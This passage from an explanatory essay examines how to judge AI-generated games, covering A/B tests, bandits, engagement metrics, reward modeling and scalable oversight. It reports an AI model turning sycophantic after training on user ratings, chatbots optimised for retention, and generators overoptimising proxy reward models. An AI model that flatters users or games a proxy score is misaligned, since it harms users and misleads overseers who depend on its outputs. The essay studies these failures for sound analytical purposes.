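Khajah and colleagues (2016) used this method on simple action games. They paid people to play for a few minutes, then let them stop or continue without pay. Some settings, such as the spacing of obstacles, changed the difficulty openly. Another gave hidden help by slightly correcting the player's path. Changing the visible difficulty affected engagement only when combined with the hidden help, which suggests that people keep playing when they feel competent.

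The method reduces the number of players needed when good designs lie close together. It is less useful if a tiny change, such as one extra point of damage, creates an exploit, because the model will predict that the altered design plays much like its neighbors. The design it finds is also best only by the chosen measure. In this case, the search could raise playing time by leading people to overestimate their skill.

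### Shifting players toward the winner

An ordinary A/B test keeps sending half the players to the worse version until the test ends. A *multi-armed bandit* is an algorithm that sends more players to whichever version is doing better. The name comes from a gambler who must try several slot machines with unknown payouts but wants to spend most of the money on the best one. Mohsen Bayati told Stanford Graduate School of Business that the main early motivation for these algorithms was clinical trials, in which half the patients may receive an inferior treatment.

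*Thompson sampling*, a common form of adaptive experiment, gives each version to new players with a probability equal to its current chance of being the best. Suppose that 45 of 100 players have returned to version A and 40 of 100 to version B. With no other information, A has about a 76% chance of being better, so about 76% of the next players get it. If 450 of 1,000 players had returned to A and 400 of 1,000 to B, A's share would be about 99%.

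Assigning more players to the versions that perform best helps players but gives designers less information about the other versions. *Trading off rewards and errors in multi-armed bandits* (2026) tested this conflict in a simulation using data from Treefrog Treasure, a game about fractions in which 34,197 players had each received one of 64 versions. A standard bandit algorithm gave players a better experience but ranked the versions less accurately than a method that balanced the two goals. A designer planning the next game may need that ranking.

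A bandit can also create a difference that does not exist. Suppose versions A and B are identical, and a lucky start makes the algorithm prefer A:

| | Players who got A | Players who got B | Return rate for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 500 | 500 | 40% |
| Second week, with keener players | 900 | 100 | 60% |
| Overall return rate | 53% | 43% | |

This is another case of Simpson's paradox, because more of the keen players received A. Comparing the versions within each week removes the error, but an analyst has to know that the population changed. *Statistical Consequences of using Multiarmed Bandits to Conduct Adaptive Educational Experiments* (2019) warns of a similar problem in experiments where students choose when to take part.

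Bandits work best when results arrive quickly. *Adversarial bandits for drawing generalizable conclusions in non-adversarial experiments* makes this point about teaching methods whose effects researchers can measure soon afterward. If the goal is retention after seven days, the algorithm has no results to learn from for the first week. Spotify's *multi armed bandit* explains why the company left bandits out of its testing platform for product decisions. Bandits estimate effect sizes poorly, and they pursue a single reward, while a product team also has to watch for harm to other measures.

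### The enormous submarine

Lomas and his colleagues also used bandits to choose designs for Battleship Numberline. In the first experiment, they split 10,832 players among three assignment algorithms, each testing six combinations of target type and size. *Continuous improvement* (Lomas, Patel and Forlizzi, 2018) reports that players attempted more estimates in total under the bandits than under random assignment.

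The researchers then added some deliberately bad designs and ran the system on 5,849 more players. *Designing Data-Informed Intelligent Systems to Create Positive Impact* (Lomas, Patel and Forlizzi, 2021) reports that some of the bad designs did best, including one with a submarine so large that it was almost impossible to miss. The algorithm gave such designs to most players, and people began phoning to report bugs. The team had to explain that the game was working as intended, because the algorithm was choosing the designs that pupils played most.

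The designers objected to these versions because the game was meant to teach mathematics, and a player can hit a huge target without estimating carefully. The versions also looked wrong. Nobody had written down that a submarine should be a reasonable size, and the designers didn't realize they cared about this until they saw the result. Their monitoring screen showed each version's score but no pictures.

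*Interface design optimization as a multi-armed bandit problem* (Lomas, Forlizzi and colleagues, 2016) concludes that bandits make this kind of design work more efficient, but that people must check that the system is optimizing the right measure. The 2021 paper suggests that the team could have rewarded accuracy as well as the number of estimates. That might not have helped, because in the 2013 experiment players' estimates were about equally accurate for all three target sizes, at 79% to 80%, and the number of hits rose with target size. Large targets did worse only on players' rate of improvement, which takes many attempts per player to measure.

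The team noticed the problem because a giant submarine is ridiculous to look at. A subtler flaw, such as rewards timed to make stopping difficult, could raise the same score without prompting any phone calls. (The next section covers whether playing time measures quality at all.)

### When players affect each other

A/B tests assume that one player's version does not affect another player's results, which is often false in multiplayer games. Suppose that players win half their matches and 40% return the following week. A developer gives a stronger sword to a random half of them. Those players now win 60% of their matches and 45% return, while the others win 40% and only 35% return. The test shows a 10-point gain in retention, but once everyone has the sword, players win half their matches again and retention goes back to 40%.

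Players can also affect each other outside matches. Eppo, which sells software for running experiments, notes that highly engaged player communities make it hard to test prices or ways of matching opponents. A player who learns that a friend paid half as much for the same item may quit because of the difference rather than the price itself.

The usual remedy is to assign whole groups or servers, so that everyone who plays together has the same version. This takes many more players, because people on one server resemble each other. The required number grows by a factor of

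1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the number of players per server and ρ is the share of the variation in retention that comes from differences between servers. With 1,000 players per server and a ρ of only 1%, the factor is about 11. Detecting the rise from 40% to 41% would then take about 422 servers for each version instead of 38,400 individual players. Even this doesn't fully separate the versions if players move between servers or trade in a shared market.

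### When the effect changes with time

Players may log in to try a new feature simply because it is new, producing a rise in play that fades once they have seen everything. Play can also drop at first because experienced players dislike having to relearn something that they later come to prefer. Running the test only on newcomers avoids both effects, but doesn't measure how existing players respond.

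To measure the lasting effect, a developer can release the change to most players and keep a random group, a *holdout*, on the old version for months. With 5% of players in the holdout, detecting a one-point difference in retention takes about 404,000 players in all. Meanwhile, the developer has to maintain two versions, and if the change is good, the holdout goes without it. In a competitive game, the two groups may not be able to play together.

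Some effects, such as regret over the time spent, can appear too late for even a holdout to detect. Developers therefore look for a *surrogate*, a short-term result that predicts the long-term one. For example, they might use return visits in the first week to predict whether people will still be playing after a year.

To validate an early result as a surrogate for a later one, developers need past experiments that ran long enough to measure both. They can then check whether the changes that improved the early result also improved the later one, and by how much. A correlation across players isn't enough, because enthusiasts are more likely both to return in the first week and to stay for a year, and a daily gift could raise early visits without making anyone more enthusiastic.

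Battleship Numberline shows why this check matters. Making the targets larger increased playing time but apparently slowed improvement. Playing time had seemed a reasonable surrogate for learning because more practice normally helps people learn. Validating a surrogate also requires years of tests, and the surrogate may still fail for a kind of change that those tests did not include. A newly generated game has no such history, and borrowing a surrogate from other games means assuming that its players will respond the same way.

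### Players who do not know they are in a test

The people who phoned about bugs in Battleship Numberline evidently did not know that an algorithm was choosing what pupils saw. Companies usually rely on general terms of use to permit such tests. Facebook relied on its terms in 2012, when researchers changed the number of emotional posts shown to about 690,000 users for a week. They wanted to learn whether moods spread between people. After the results appeared in 2014, many critics objected that nobody had asked the users for permission.

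Players asked to consent to each test may behave differently because they know exactly what it changes. If Khajah and colleagues had told people about the hidden help, it could not have made them feel more skilled. Developers can instead ask players to join a testing program without describing each experiment, and explain the details afterward. But these volunteers, like those in a beta test, may be more enthusiastic than other players.

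How much permission a test needs also depends on how it could affect people. Few players would mind a test of two button colors. They have more reason to object if the versions differ in price, or if a version hides help or encourages longer play. This is particularly true when the players are children, since a parent or school would normally decide for them. Academic researchers often need outside approval for experiments on people, but a company testing its own game often does not.

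The pupils who played Battleship Numberline were anonymous, which protected their privacy but prevented the researchers from asking them why they kept playing or telling them about the test afterwards.

Bandits may be fairer than ordinary tests if the algorithm's measure of a poor version matches the players' interests, because fewer people then receive a poor version, a point Lomas and colleagues raised in 2016. In the experiment with the enormous submarine, the algorithm moved most pupils toward designs that were probably worse for learning, whereas random assignment would have given each design to an equal share of pupils.

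## Engagement as a stand-in for quality

*Engagement* is measured use, such as playing time, return visits, likes or spending. Most games have too few players for a controlled experiment, but their makers can still measure how long people stay. A platform that hosts thousands of games can use engagement data to compare the AI models that wrote the games.

### Ranking AI models by playing time

Playgama, a company that hosts browser games, published such a comparison in October 2026. Its AI Game Index covers 4,200 games that appeared on its Sandbox platform between September 22 and October 21. Feld (2026), in *Playgama launches AI Game Index to rank coding agents*, gives these figures:

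| Model | Share of new games | Median likes per 1,000 plays | Median time per play |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Astra | 3.8% | 65 | 4:58 |
| OpenAI Sol | 11% | 58 | 4:30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 8% | 58 | 3:56 |
| DeepSeek | 1.6% | 42 | 4:32 |
| Gemini Pro | 1.9% | 40 | 4:25 |
| Claude Opus | 54% | 39 | 4:30 |
| Claude Fable | 3% | 30 | 3:45 |
| Gemini Flash | 1.8% | 30 | 3:28 |

Developers used Opus for more than half the games, but players gave Astra's games the most likes and spent the longest on them. The two rankings sometimes differ, with Sonnet tied for second in likes but sixth in playing time. Astra's lead over Opus is consistent with *AAAWorld*, in which raters who didn't know which model had made a game also preferred Astra's on average.

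The index can't separate the effect of the model from the effect of the developer who used it. Developers picked their own model, and those who picked Astra may have had more experience, revised their games more often or preferred genres that take longer to play. *AAAWorld* avoided this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

Playgama also doesn't show every game to the same number or kind of players. In 80 Level's *Playgama Sandbox Creates a Faster Route From Prototype to Players* (2026), the company's founder, Dmitry Kachmar, explains that the platform recommends a game more widely if it keeps people engaged. Developers can bring in more players by starting a "boost". On one of Playgama's lists of top games, the first had 985 plays, the tenth 301 and the thirtieth 76. A game that typically gets 65 likes per 1,000 plays would get about five likes from 76 plays, but luck alone could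 give it anything from one to nine.

A session counts as a play only if it lasts at least 30 seconds, so the number of likes per 1,000 plays doesn't reflect how many people leave sooner. Suppose 2,000 people open each of two games. In the first, 1,800 leave within 30 seconds and 13 of the other 200 like it, which gives 65 likes per 1,000 plays. In the second, everyone stays and 80 people like it, which gives only 40 likes per 1,000 plays.

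Playgama has a commercial interest in these figures. It offers publishing, initial players and advertising to people who make games with AI, and Kachmar says a game's ads earn money from its first session. This interest may explain why the index treats longer sessions as better, though it is no reason to think the figures are false.

The same data can also guide development. Smith (2026), in *Playgama launches a suite of tools*, describes software that lets an AI agent read a game's player data, revise the game and publish the new version. Kachmar expects some developers to let this cycle run without them. Engagement then becomes a target as well as a measurement, which may make it a less reliable measure of quality (Goodhart's law).

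### Why developers rely on it

Engagement data costs almost nothing to collect, because players produce it by playing. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) make this argument in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* for Chai, an app on which people talk to chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. They describe human ratings as subjective, expensive and hard to scale, and point out that ordinary conversations already contain signs of how engaging a chatbot is, since people who find its replies captivating will probably talk for longer and come back.

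The data also come from people who chose to play and could leave at any time, unlike participants in a playtest. Kachmar argues that an agent with well-placed event logs can see where players give up and what they most enjoy doing.

A developer would also find it harder to fake engagement than to pass a checklist. The fake restaurant game in the section on AI agents passed every functional test, but few people would have played it for five minutes. Researchers can also use engagement to correct what players say about themselves. Players may say they want a challenge and then spend longer on an easier version, as they did in the Battleship experiments.

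These advantages depend on having players. Kicevski (2026) reports in *Steam AI Disclosures More Than Quintupled Since 2024* that 83% of games released in November 2026 on Steam, a large online store for PC games, never had more than ten people playing at once. Over two years, the number of games on Steam that disclosed AI use rose from 2,215 to 12,311. For most new games, engagement data will be too sparse to distinguish quality from luck.

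Playing time may also be a poor measure of what players think of a game. In *AAAWorld*, the correlation between session length and ratings was only 0.16. If playing time tracks quality equally weakly, choosing the longest-played of 1,000 games would gain about half a standard deviation in quality, roughly what the checklist achieved. This estimate may be too low, because the raters played at the researchers' request and averages over many people who chose to play would be less noisy.

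### Difficulty set to keep people playing

*Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (Xue et al., 2017) describes a system that the game publisher Electronic Arts used explicitly to increase engagement. Earlier systems made a game easier when a player seemed frustrated and harder when a player seemed bored. This one models the game as a network of states, with a probability of moving from each state to the next, and adjusts the difficulty to maximize the total time a player is expected to keep playing. In several of the company's games, engagement rose by up to 9%, with a neutral effect on revenue.

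An invented example shows how this target can part from what players want. Suppose a player has reached the last level, where 20% of people quit after each failed attempt and everyone stops after passing. If the chance of passing is w, the expected number of attempts is

1 / (1 − 0.8(1 − w)).

Suppose a player retries a level until they pass it or quit, with a one-in-five chance of quitting after each failure. They will make an average of 1.7 attempts if they pass half the time, 3.6 if they pass a tenth of the time, and 5 if the level is impossible. A program that maximized attempts would therefore never let anyone finish the game. Real players would probably quit faster as they became more frustrated, which limits the effect, but a target of maximum attempts still gives no value to finishing.

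When a game still has levels left, passing one gives players more to play, so making the game easier can keep them playing. Columbia Business School's *Easier games more revenue* describes an experiment in which players of an easier version played on one more day and for ten more rounds within a month. *Personalized games* reports that they bought less help in the rounds made easier but stayed longer and spent more overall. Engagement and revenue both increased, and enjoyment probably did too.

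Engagement can also conflict with fairness. INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026) summarizes a study which found that matching players of equal skill does not necessarily keep them playing longest, and that a system can keep them longer by accounting for how they respond to recent wins and losses. Such a system might give someone an easy opponent after several defeats. That player may be happier, but the opponent has unknowingly entered an uneven match, and a designer would learn less about the game's balance from win rates in those matches.

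### Playing time and well-being

If longer play meant a better experience, people who play more might also feel better. Early research on this relied on players' own estimates of how long they played, which are often wrong. Several later studies used game companies' logs instead.

Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski (2021) surveyed 2,756 players of Animal Crossing: New Horizons and 518 players of Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville, and compared their well-being with their logged play time over the previous two weeks. They found a small positive correlation, which could mean that play improves people's mood, that people in a good mood play more, or that contented players are more likely to answer surveys. Fewer than 2% of the players the companies invited took part.

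Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022) followed 38,935 players of seven games for six weeks. They found little or no evidence that playing time affected well-being in either direction. By their estimate, the average player would have to play ten hours a day more than usual to notice a difference. Well-being was more closely related to people's reasons for playing. Those who played because they wanted to tended to feel better than those who felt they had to.

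Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues (2025) studied a wider range of games, following 703 adults in the United States who had played 150 Nintendo Switch games for more than 140,000 hours in total. Playing time did not predict well-being over periods from an hour to a year, but players' ratings of how much value games added to their lives did. Players reported both this value and their well-being in questionnaires, so cheerful people may simply have rated both highly.

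These results are evidence against both the fear that every extra hour harms players and the assumption that extra hours benefit them. An average effect near zero could also combine gains for some people with losses for others. Well-being is also a demanding test, because a delightful game may not measurably change someone's satisfaction with life. But a developer who wants to know whether a game is good for its players will learn more by asking what they think of the time they spent on it than by measuring how long they played.

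### Spending that comes from a few players

Revenue can mislead as a measure of quality, though it seems stricter than playing time because people have to spend money. Some of that spending may reflect gambling problems rather than the quality of the game. Zendle and Cairns (2018) surveyed 7,422 players and found that those with more severe gambling problems spent more on *loot boxes*, which are purchases whose contents are random. The severity of the problem accounted for about 5% of the variation in spending.

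In 2021, Close and colleagues combined survey data on 7,767 people who bought loot boxes. Spending rose with problem-gambling scores but not with income, and the top 5% of spenders accounted for about half of the money. These surveys can't show whether loot boxes cause gambling problems or attract people who already have them, but the danger of using revenue as a score is similar either way. If revenue is this concentrated, a generator trained to raise it will mostly learn what makes the top spenders spend, and some of them will be people who can't easily stop.

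### Players who stay longer than they want to

Engagement figures can mislead even a well-meaning platform. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider a platform that wants only to make its users happy but can observe only what they do. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that the host will move the bowl out of reach.

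Their model concerns feeds of posts or videos, but it works equally well for a game that people play in rounds:

1. A player has a considered side and an impulsive side. The considered side gets an average value of v from each round until it has had enough. After each round it still wants more with probability q, so it wants 1/(1 − q) rounds on average.
2. Each round costs the player W, the value of whatever else they could have done with the time.
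3. After any round, the impulsive side wants another with probability p. If it does, the player continues without thinking. The considered side can end the session only when the impulsive side is quiet.
4. Once the considered side has had enough, the impulsive side therefore adds p/(1 − p) unwanted rounds on average. Each costs W and gives nothing in return.
5. The average session lasts 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p) rounds. Its net value to the player is (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).
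6. The considered side foresees all of this when it decides whether to open the game. If the net value is negative, the player stays away.

The developer sees how long a session lasts but not what it was worth. With v = 2 and W = 1, four versions of a game might compare as follows:

| Version | q | p | Rounds wanted | Unwanted rounds | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
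| More interesting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| Harder still to put down | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third versions would look like similar successes in an A/B test of session length, although one doubles the value to players and the other removes most of it. In the last version, a session would last 14 rounds and leave the player worse off by 4, so the player never starts one. As a developer makes the game harder to put down, sessions get longer until players suddenly quit altogether. This matches a familiar pattern on social media, where people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

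Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging version of a product isn't the best one, it must either be harder to put down or hold people's interest for longer while giving them less per round. Padding a game can do the second, for example by making players complete ten rounds to earn a sword that used to take five. If players want to play ten rounds worth 1.3 each instead of five worth 2 each, sessions double in length, but the net value falls from 5 to 3 after subtracting 1 per round for the player's time. Players get less from the game even though they have no impulse to resist.

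In the model, the most engaging version is nearly the best if no version is very hard to put down and all versions offer about the same value per round. A developer comparing puzzle games that don't reward daily visits may be close to meeting these conditions, but a developer who lets an AI agent try any design that raises playing time is not, because the agent can find ways to raise p as easily as q.

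One can object to treating a player's considered preferences as the real ones. Somebody who planned to play for half an hour and played for two hours may be glad they did, and people sometimes undervalue fun when they plan their time. The model also assumes that players predict their own behavior correctly. If they don't, they will keep opening a game that wastes their time, and the developer won't be warned by seeing them quit.

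### Chatbots trained on users' reactions

The chatbot app Chai used engagement as a training signal. Irvine and colleagues used 50 million partial conversations from the app to train a reward model to predict whether a user would continue after a given reply, whether the user would keep the reply instead of pressing a button to get a different one, or both. The chatbot then wrote four replies for each turn, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted score.

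To compare the three targets, the researchers gave each version, and one without a reward model, to a separate group of new users for thirty days:

| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in retention after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes, so a 30% rise would take thirty-day retention from, for example, 10% of users to 13%. The target that increased conversation length the most also had the smallest effect on retention. Two measures of engagement can therefore rank the same products in opposite orders, whether or not either one measures quality.

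The experiment is strong evidence that developers can train a chatbot to bring people back, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot was good for them. Retention was the company's goal, so a version that made lonely people dependent on it would have scored as well as one that people valued. The results date from a time when chatbots were much weaker, but the method needs only a button and a log, which almost every AI product has.

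OpenAI had a related problem with an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. It released the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing their doubts, anger or impulses. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said it had added, among other changes, a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

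The update had done well in OpenAI's automatic evaluations, and users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results from users and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault. Users' immediate reactions had helped train the model and were then part of the basis for approving it, so a reply that pleased people without helping them could do well in both training and testing. The testers' unease came from a different kind of judgment. Experts shouldn't always overrule the data, since John Hopson's objections to the online system of Halo 2 were probably mistaken. But when experienced testers' judgments conflict with engagement figures, a developer has a reason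 to find out why before releasing the product to everyone.

### Usage data as evidence of harm

Regulators have begun to treat high engagement, which a product team might report as good news, as a possible sign of compulsive use. In February 2026, the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design breached the Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on online platforms. It cited endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations. It also said TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors spend on it at night. TikTok rejected the finding.

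The Commission suggested effective breaks as one remedy, and Kleinberg and colleagues show that breaks can also serve as a test. A player who still wants more will continue after a short pause, while one who stayed on impulse has a chance to leave. If pauses barely change session length, the developer learns that most of the play was wanted, but if many people leave at the first pause, much of it probably wasn't.

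### Asking players what they regret

Developers can also ask people how long they meant to play and compare the answers with the log of how long they did. The log alone doesn't separate intended rounds from extra ones. If players in the model want five rounds and play nine, the four extra rounds imply a p of 0.8, because p/(1 − p) is then 4.

Reducing regret to zero would be a poor goal, however. A game that nobody opens causes no regret, and some features make a game both more enjoyable and harder to put down. Suppose that raising p from 0 to 1 also raises the value of a round steadily from 2 to 3, with q at 0.8 and W at 1 as before:

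| Version | p | Unwanted rounds | Session length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least regret | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Best for the player | 0.55 | 1.2 | 6.2 | 6.5 |
| Most engagement | 0.90 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 0 |

The best version leaves players with a little regret. Players spend more than twice as long on the most engaging version, but on balance they gain nothing from it.

The timing of a survey also matters. Players asked at the end of a session are still excited or annoyed, whereas those asked a month later have had time to regret playing. But players who regret a game are less likely to answer its developer's questions. Suppose 300 of 1,000 players regret the time they spent, and 5% of them reply to a survey, compared with 20% of the others. The developer will receive 15 replies from players with regrets and 140 from the rest, and will estimate that about 10% of players have regrets when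 the true share is 30%.

Surveys also need many players. If answers on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.5, detecting a difference of 0.1 points between two versions takes about 3,600 answers per version. If 2% of players respond, the developer has to invite about 180,000 players for each version.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check engagement metrics rather than replace them. A platform could survey users in some of its experiments to test whether session length is a good proxy for satisfaction. It could also compare satisfaction across sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content may be valuable but hard to stop using.

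### Several measures with limits

Many companies choose one measure to improve and set limits on others. A developer might accept a change that increases playing time only if regret, refunds and the share of players who quit for good do not rise. Kleinberg and colleagues give a reason to track how many people open a product as well as how long their sessions last. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the product, it may have become less worth starting even though it is harder to stop using.

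How well a limit on regret works depends on how small a rise the trial can detect. If 40% of players report some regret, a trial with 384 players per version would usually miss a rise smaller than about 7 percentage points. A rule that blocks only statistically significant harm would then have about a 70% chance of approving a change that raises regret by 5 points, and could approve several such changes in a row. A stricter rule would require the developer to show that any rise in regret is below a stated size, so a small sample would make approval harder.

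Limits also cover only the harms that someone thought to measure. OpenAI had no limit on sycophancy because it wasn't tracking it, just as the designers of Battleship Numberline had never set a maximum submarine size. An automated generator that searches thousands of designs is more likely than a human team to produce one with an unmeasured harm, so developers who use such a generator should also inspect the designs it produces.

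### Ratings and reviews

Players state their opinions directly in ratings, so developers don't have to infer them, but ratings can be too uniform to be very informative. On Chai, 84% of ratings were the maximum of four stars, which leaves little room to distinguish a good reply from an excellent one. A reward model trained to predict four-star replies had no clear effect on conversation length (a rise of 1.2%, give or take 2.5). One trained to predict replies with at least two stars raised it by 8.7%. Irvine and colleagues conclude that avoiding bad replies matters more than seeking the best-rated ones, at least for conversation length.

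Written reviews contain more detail, but they come only from players who choose to write them, some of whom are judging more than the game. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds AI stigma on Steam* reports Ross Burton's analysis of 9,879 paid games released between January and October 2025, 17.9% of which disclosed AI use. Those games received about 53% fewer reviews than otherwise similar games without a disclosure, and the reviews were more negative. Some players may avoid or mark down such games on principle. But developers who use AI may also spend less time on their games in ways the comparison couldn't account for, so part of the gap could reflect quality.

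Either explanation makes it risky to use reviews to compare AI-made games with human-made ones. Comparing AI-made games with each other avoids part of the problem if all of them disclose their use of AI. The text of a review can also be more useful than its score. A reviewer who describes losing to the same unbeatable opening, or regretting a purchase, gives the developer something to check in the logs.

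## Supervising a generator before the evidence is in

By the time players have reviewed a game or stopped playing it, its generator may have made thousands more. The developer has to decide what to reward in training and what to publish before that evidence arrives.

### Why live results are hard to train on

A developer could skip proxies and train a generator directly on what players do, but this would be extremely slow. In one experiment described below, a model that learned to write stories directly from an expert's scores needed on the order of 100,000 scores, in batches of 64. At that batch size, 100,000 games would take about 1,560 batches. If the developer had to wait a week after each batch to see whether players came back, training would take about 30 years.

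Each result would also be noisy. If 100 people try a game that 12% of players return to, luck alone typically shifts the measured rate by about 3 percentage points. Even an accurate rate doesn't show which of the game's many design choices kept players from returning, which is called the *credit assignment* problem.

Learning from use also exposes users to bad games, because the generator learns that a game is bad only after somebody has played it. Online advertisers have the same problem. According to *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026), the ads that users had already seen provided too little training data, and trying out new choices on live users could noticeably hurt results. The developers therefore trained a model on past results to score ads that nobody had seen yet.

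### Learning what to reward

In 2018, Leike, Krueger and colleagues, in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed a general way to train AI systems on goals that nobody can write down as a formula. Their method, *reward modeling*, works as follows:

1. A person judges some of the system's outputs.
2. A reward model learns to predict those judgments.
3. The system trains on the reward model's scores, which are available at once.
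4. The person keeps judging new outputs during training, so that the reward model can learn from its mistakes.

The person judges only the result, and the training algorithm identifies which choices led to it. Step 4 guards against overoptimization. Leike and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with Atari video games in which a program trained against a reward model that no longer received feedback. The reward model's scores kept rising while the program's real game scores collapsed.

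The proposal assumes that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. That no longer holds for games, because a language model can write one faster than anyone can find out whether it is balanced. Leike and colleagues recognized that some results are too hard for people to judge unaided, and gave delayed effects as one reason. Their example was the release of a new gene into an ecosystem.

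Meta has used reward models to develop chatbot characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions. The main reward model learned from trained annotators' comparisons of pairs of replies. The team gave less weight to models that predicted users' reactions, because data on those reactions were noisy. It then ran a week-long A/B test of each new version, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

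Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased engagement. The exception was version 12, for which use per active user fell by 2.9% in the live test. The reward model preferred version 12's replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time on conversations drawn from users, an unusually high rate, but only 43.7% of the time on conversations from internal testing. The team now tries to keep the rate on user conversations below 65% and treats a large gap between the two rates as a warning.

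The 65% limit is based on one failure and three later versions. The live tests also measured engagement, which can rise without users being better off. But the gap was visible before the live test began. A game developer could likewise compare scores on the kinds of games used to train the reward model with scores on other kinds, and investigate when only the first set of scores improves.

### Whether AI assistance can replace the missing evidence

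*Scalable oversight* means helping people supervise AI systems on work they could not judge well unaided. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists several methods, including AI critics that point out flaws and debates between AI systems. Another is *recursive reward modeling*, in which AI systems trained on simpler tasks help a person judge a harder one. For example, Leike and colleagues describe a person judging a fantasy novel with assistants that summarize the plot and check the grammar. For a game, assistants could search for exploits and summarize thousands of simulated matches.

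Dividing the work helps only if each part is easier to judge than the whole. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that some parts will probably still require difficult judgments on which experts disagree.

How much this helps with games depends on whether the missing fact follows from the rules or from what players will do later. Yavalath's winning line followed from the rules as soon as Ludi generated them. If an AI critic had shown Browne the moves, he could have checked them in minutes. But nobody can check today whether players will be bored in three months. Two debating AI systems might improve the forecast by citing similar games and exposing weak arguments, but the judge would still be choosing between forecasts. The metagame falls between these cases, since a program can calculate the best reply to a strategy but not how soon players will adopt that reply.

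Even on questions with known answers, the evidence that AI assistance helps is mixed. Studies summarized in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) found that judges with a single AI adviser that argued for the wrong answer half the time did worse than judges with two debating advisers. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described experiments at OpenAI in which AI critics became better at finding bugs that people had planted in code, but a test of whether the critics made human judges more accurate was inconclusive. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a review of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

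### Stopping when the proxy fails

Often a person could judge any one output, but there are too many to judge them all. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, studied this problem, which is close to that of a developer with more games than testers. One version of their method has four steps:

1. An expert grades a sample of outputs and explains each grade in writing.
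2. The developer uses the explanations to write instructions for a weaker proxy judge, and keeps the instructions that best reproduce the expert's preferences.
3. The generator trains on the proxy's scores for 50 steps.
4. The expert grades 100 new outputs. If the grades have not fallen significantly, training continues. If they have, the developer collects fresh feedback, updates the proxy and repeats the process.

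In the other version, Ye and Benton trained the proxy on the expert's feedback instead of putting it in the instructions. These proxies were more robust, so the researchers updated them at fixed intervals without waiting for grades to fall.

They tested both versions on two tasks, writing 1,000-word stories and planning experiments in AI safety research. For comparison, they also trained a model with the expert grading every output. The table shows how much of that model's improvement each method achieved, and how many fewer expert grades it needed:

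| Task | How the proxy used feedback | Share of the improvement | Reduction in expert grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | Instructions | Up to 35% | 50-fold |
| Stories | Training | About 80% | Up to 20-fold |
| Stories | Training, with more feedback | 100% | 3-fold |
| Research plans | Instructions | Up to 35% | 30-fold |
| Research plans | Training | 100% | 10-fold |

Updating the instructions did not help with research plans. A proxy that never received feedback achieved 39% of the improvement on research plans if training stopped before the expert's grades fell. It achieved only 8% on stories.

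The expert's written explanations mattered more than the grades. A proxy trained only on the grades led to overoptimization within 200 steps in every round. A proxy trained only on the explanations did as well as one trained on both. Developers who collect only star ratings from playtesters may therefore be missing the most useful part of the feedback.

The savings may be smaller with human experts, because the "expert" in these experiments was a stronger language model. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice. They found overoptimization hard to reverse, so a developer is better off saving copies of the generator and returning to one from before the decline.

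The method would be practical for games if brief play were enough to judge them. In *AAAWorld*, raters played each version for a combined average of about 20 minutes. At that rate, checking 100 games for overoptimization would take 33 hours of play. The smaller of the two training setups for research plans used 3,000 graded outputs at the start and 1,500 more in each round. Grading that many games would take 1,000 hours at the start and 500 hours per round.

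But Ye and Benton treated the expert's grade as the true measure of quality. With games, a tester's first impression is itself a proxy for quality. A generator could learn to make games whose first minutes are excellent but whose remainder isn't worth playing, and testers' grades would keep rising. The developer would also need a slower check, such as asking players a month later whether the game was worth their time, and would have to revise the testers' instructions when the players' answers didn't match the testers' grades.

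### Releasing a game in stages

However a generator is trained, someone still has to decide which games to publish. One way to do this is *staged exposure*, in which a game reaches more people only after it passes tests with fewer. Automated checks come first, followed by AI agents that play the game, a small playtest, a limited release and a wide release. Before each stage, the developer decides which results would stop the release. During the stage, the developer monitors the results and keeps a way to withdraw the game or restore an earlier version.

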